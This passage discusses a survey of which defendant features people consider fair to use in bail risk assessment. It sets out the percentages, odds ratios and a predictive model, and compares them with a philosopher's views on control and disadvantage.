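| Information about the defendant | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of job and housing | 62% | 29% |
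| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

The remaining respondents were neutral. The Mechanical Turk group was more educated and more liberal than the country as a whole, and the survey dates from 2017, so the percentages are a rough guide. The other group ranked the features similarly, but its members agreed less with one another.

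Respondents clearly distinguished a defendant's own record from his friends' records. Here they agree with Jorgensen, who excludes acquaintances' arrests. But 62% thought it fair to consider whether someone had a steady job and home. Jorgensen rules out signs of disadvantage, and people often lose a job or home through bad luck.

The researchers also asked about eight properties of each feature, such as whether it was relevant, whether people could change it by choice and whether it might cause a vicious cycle. The odds that a respondent called a feature fair rose by a factor of 2.47 for each extra point of perceived relevance, but by a factor of only 1.18 for each extra point of choice. A two-point increase in relevance therefore went with a larger rise in the odds (a factor of about 6.1) than a move from the bottom to the top of the seven-point choice scale (about 2.7). Philosophers who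 centre the argument on control seem to give it more weight than these respondents did.

A single formula based on the eight properties predicted about 88% of the Mechanical Turk group's judgments of fairness. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people reason about fairness in much the same way and disagree mainly about facts, such as whether having friends with a record makes someone more likely to break the terms of bail. If so, better data could settle some of the disputes. But judgments of fairness may also shape beliefs about the facts, since a respondent who already thinks it unfair to hold a friend's arrest against someone may call it irrelevant for that reason.
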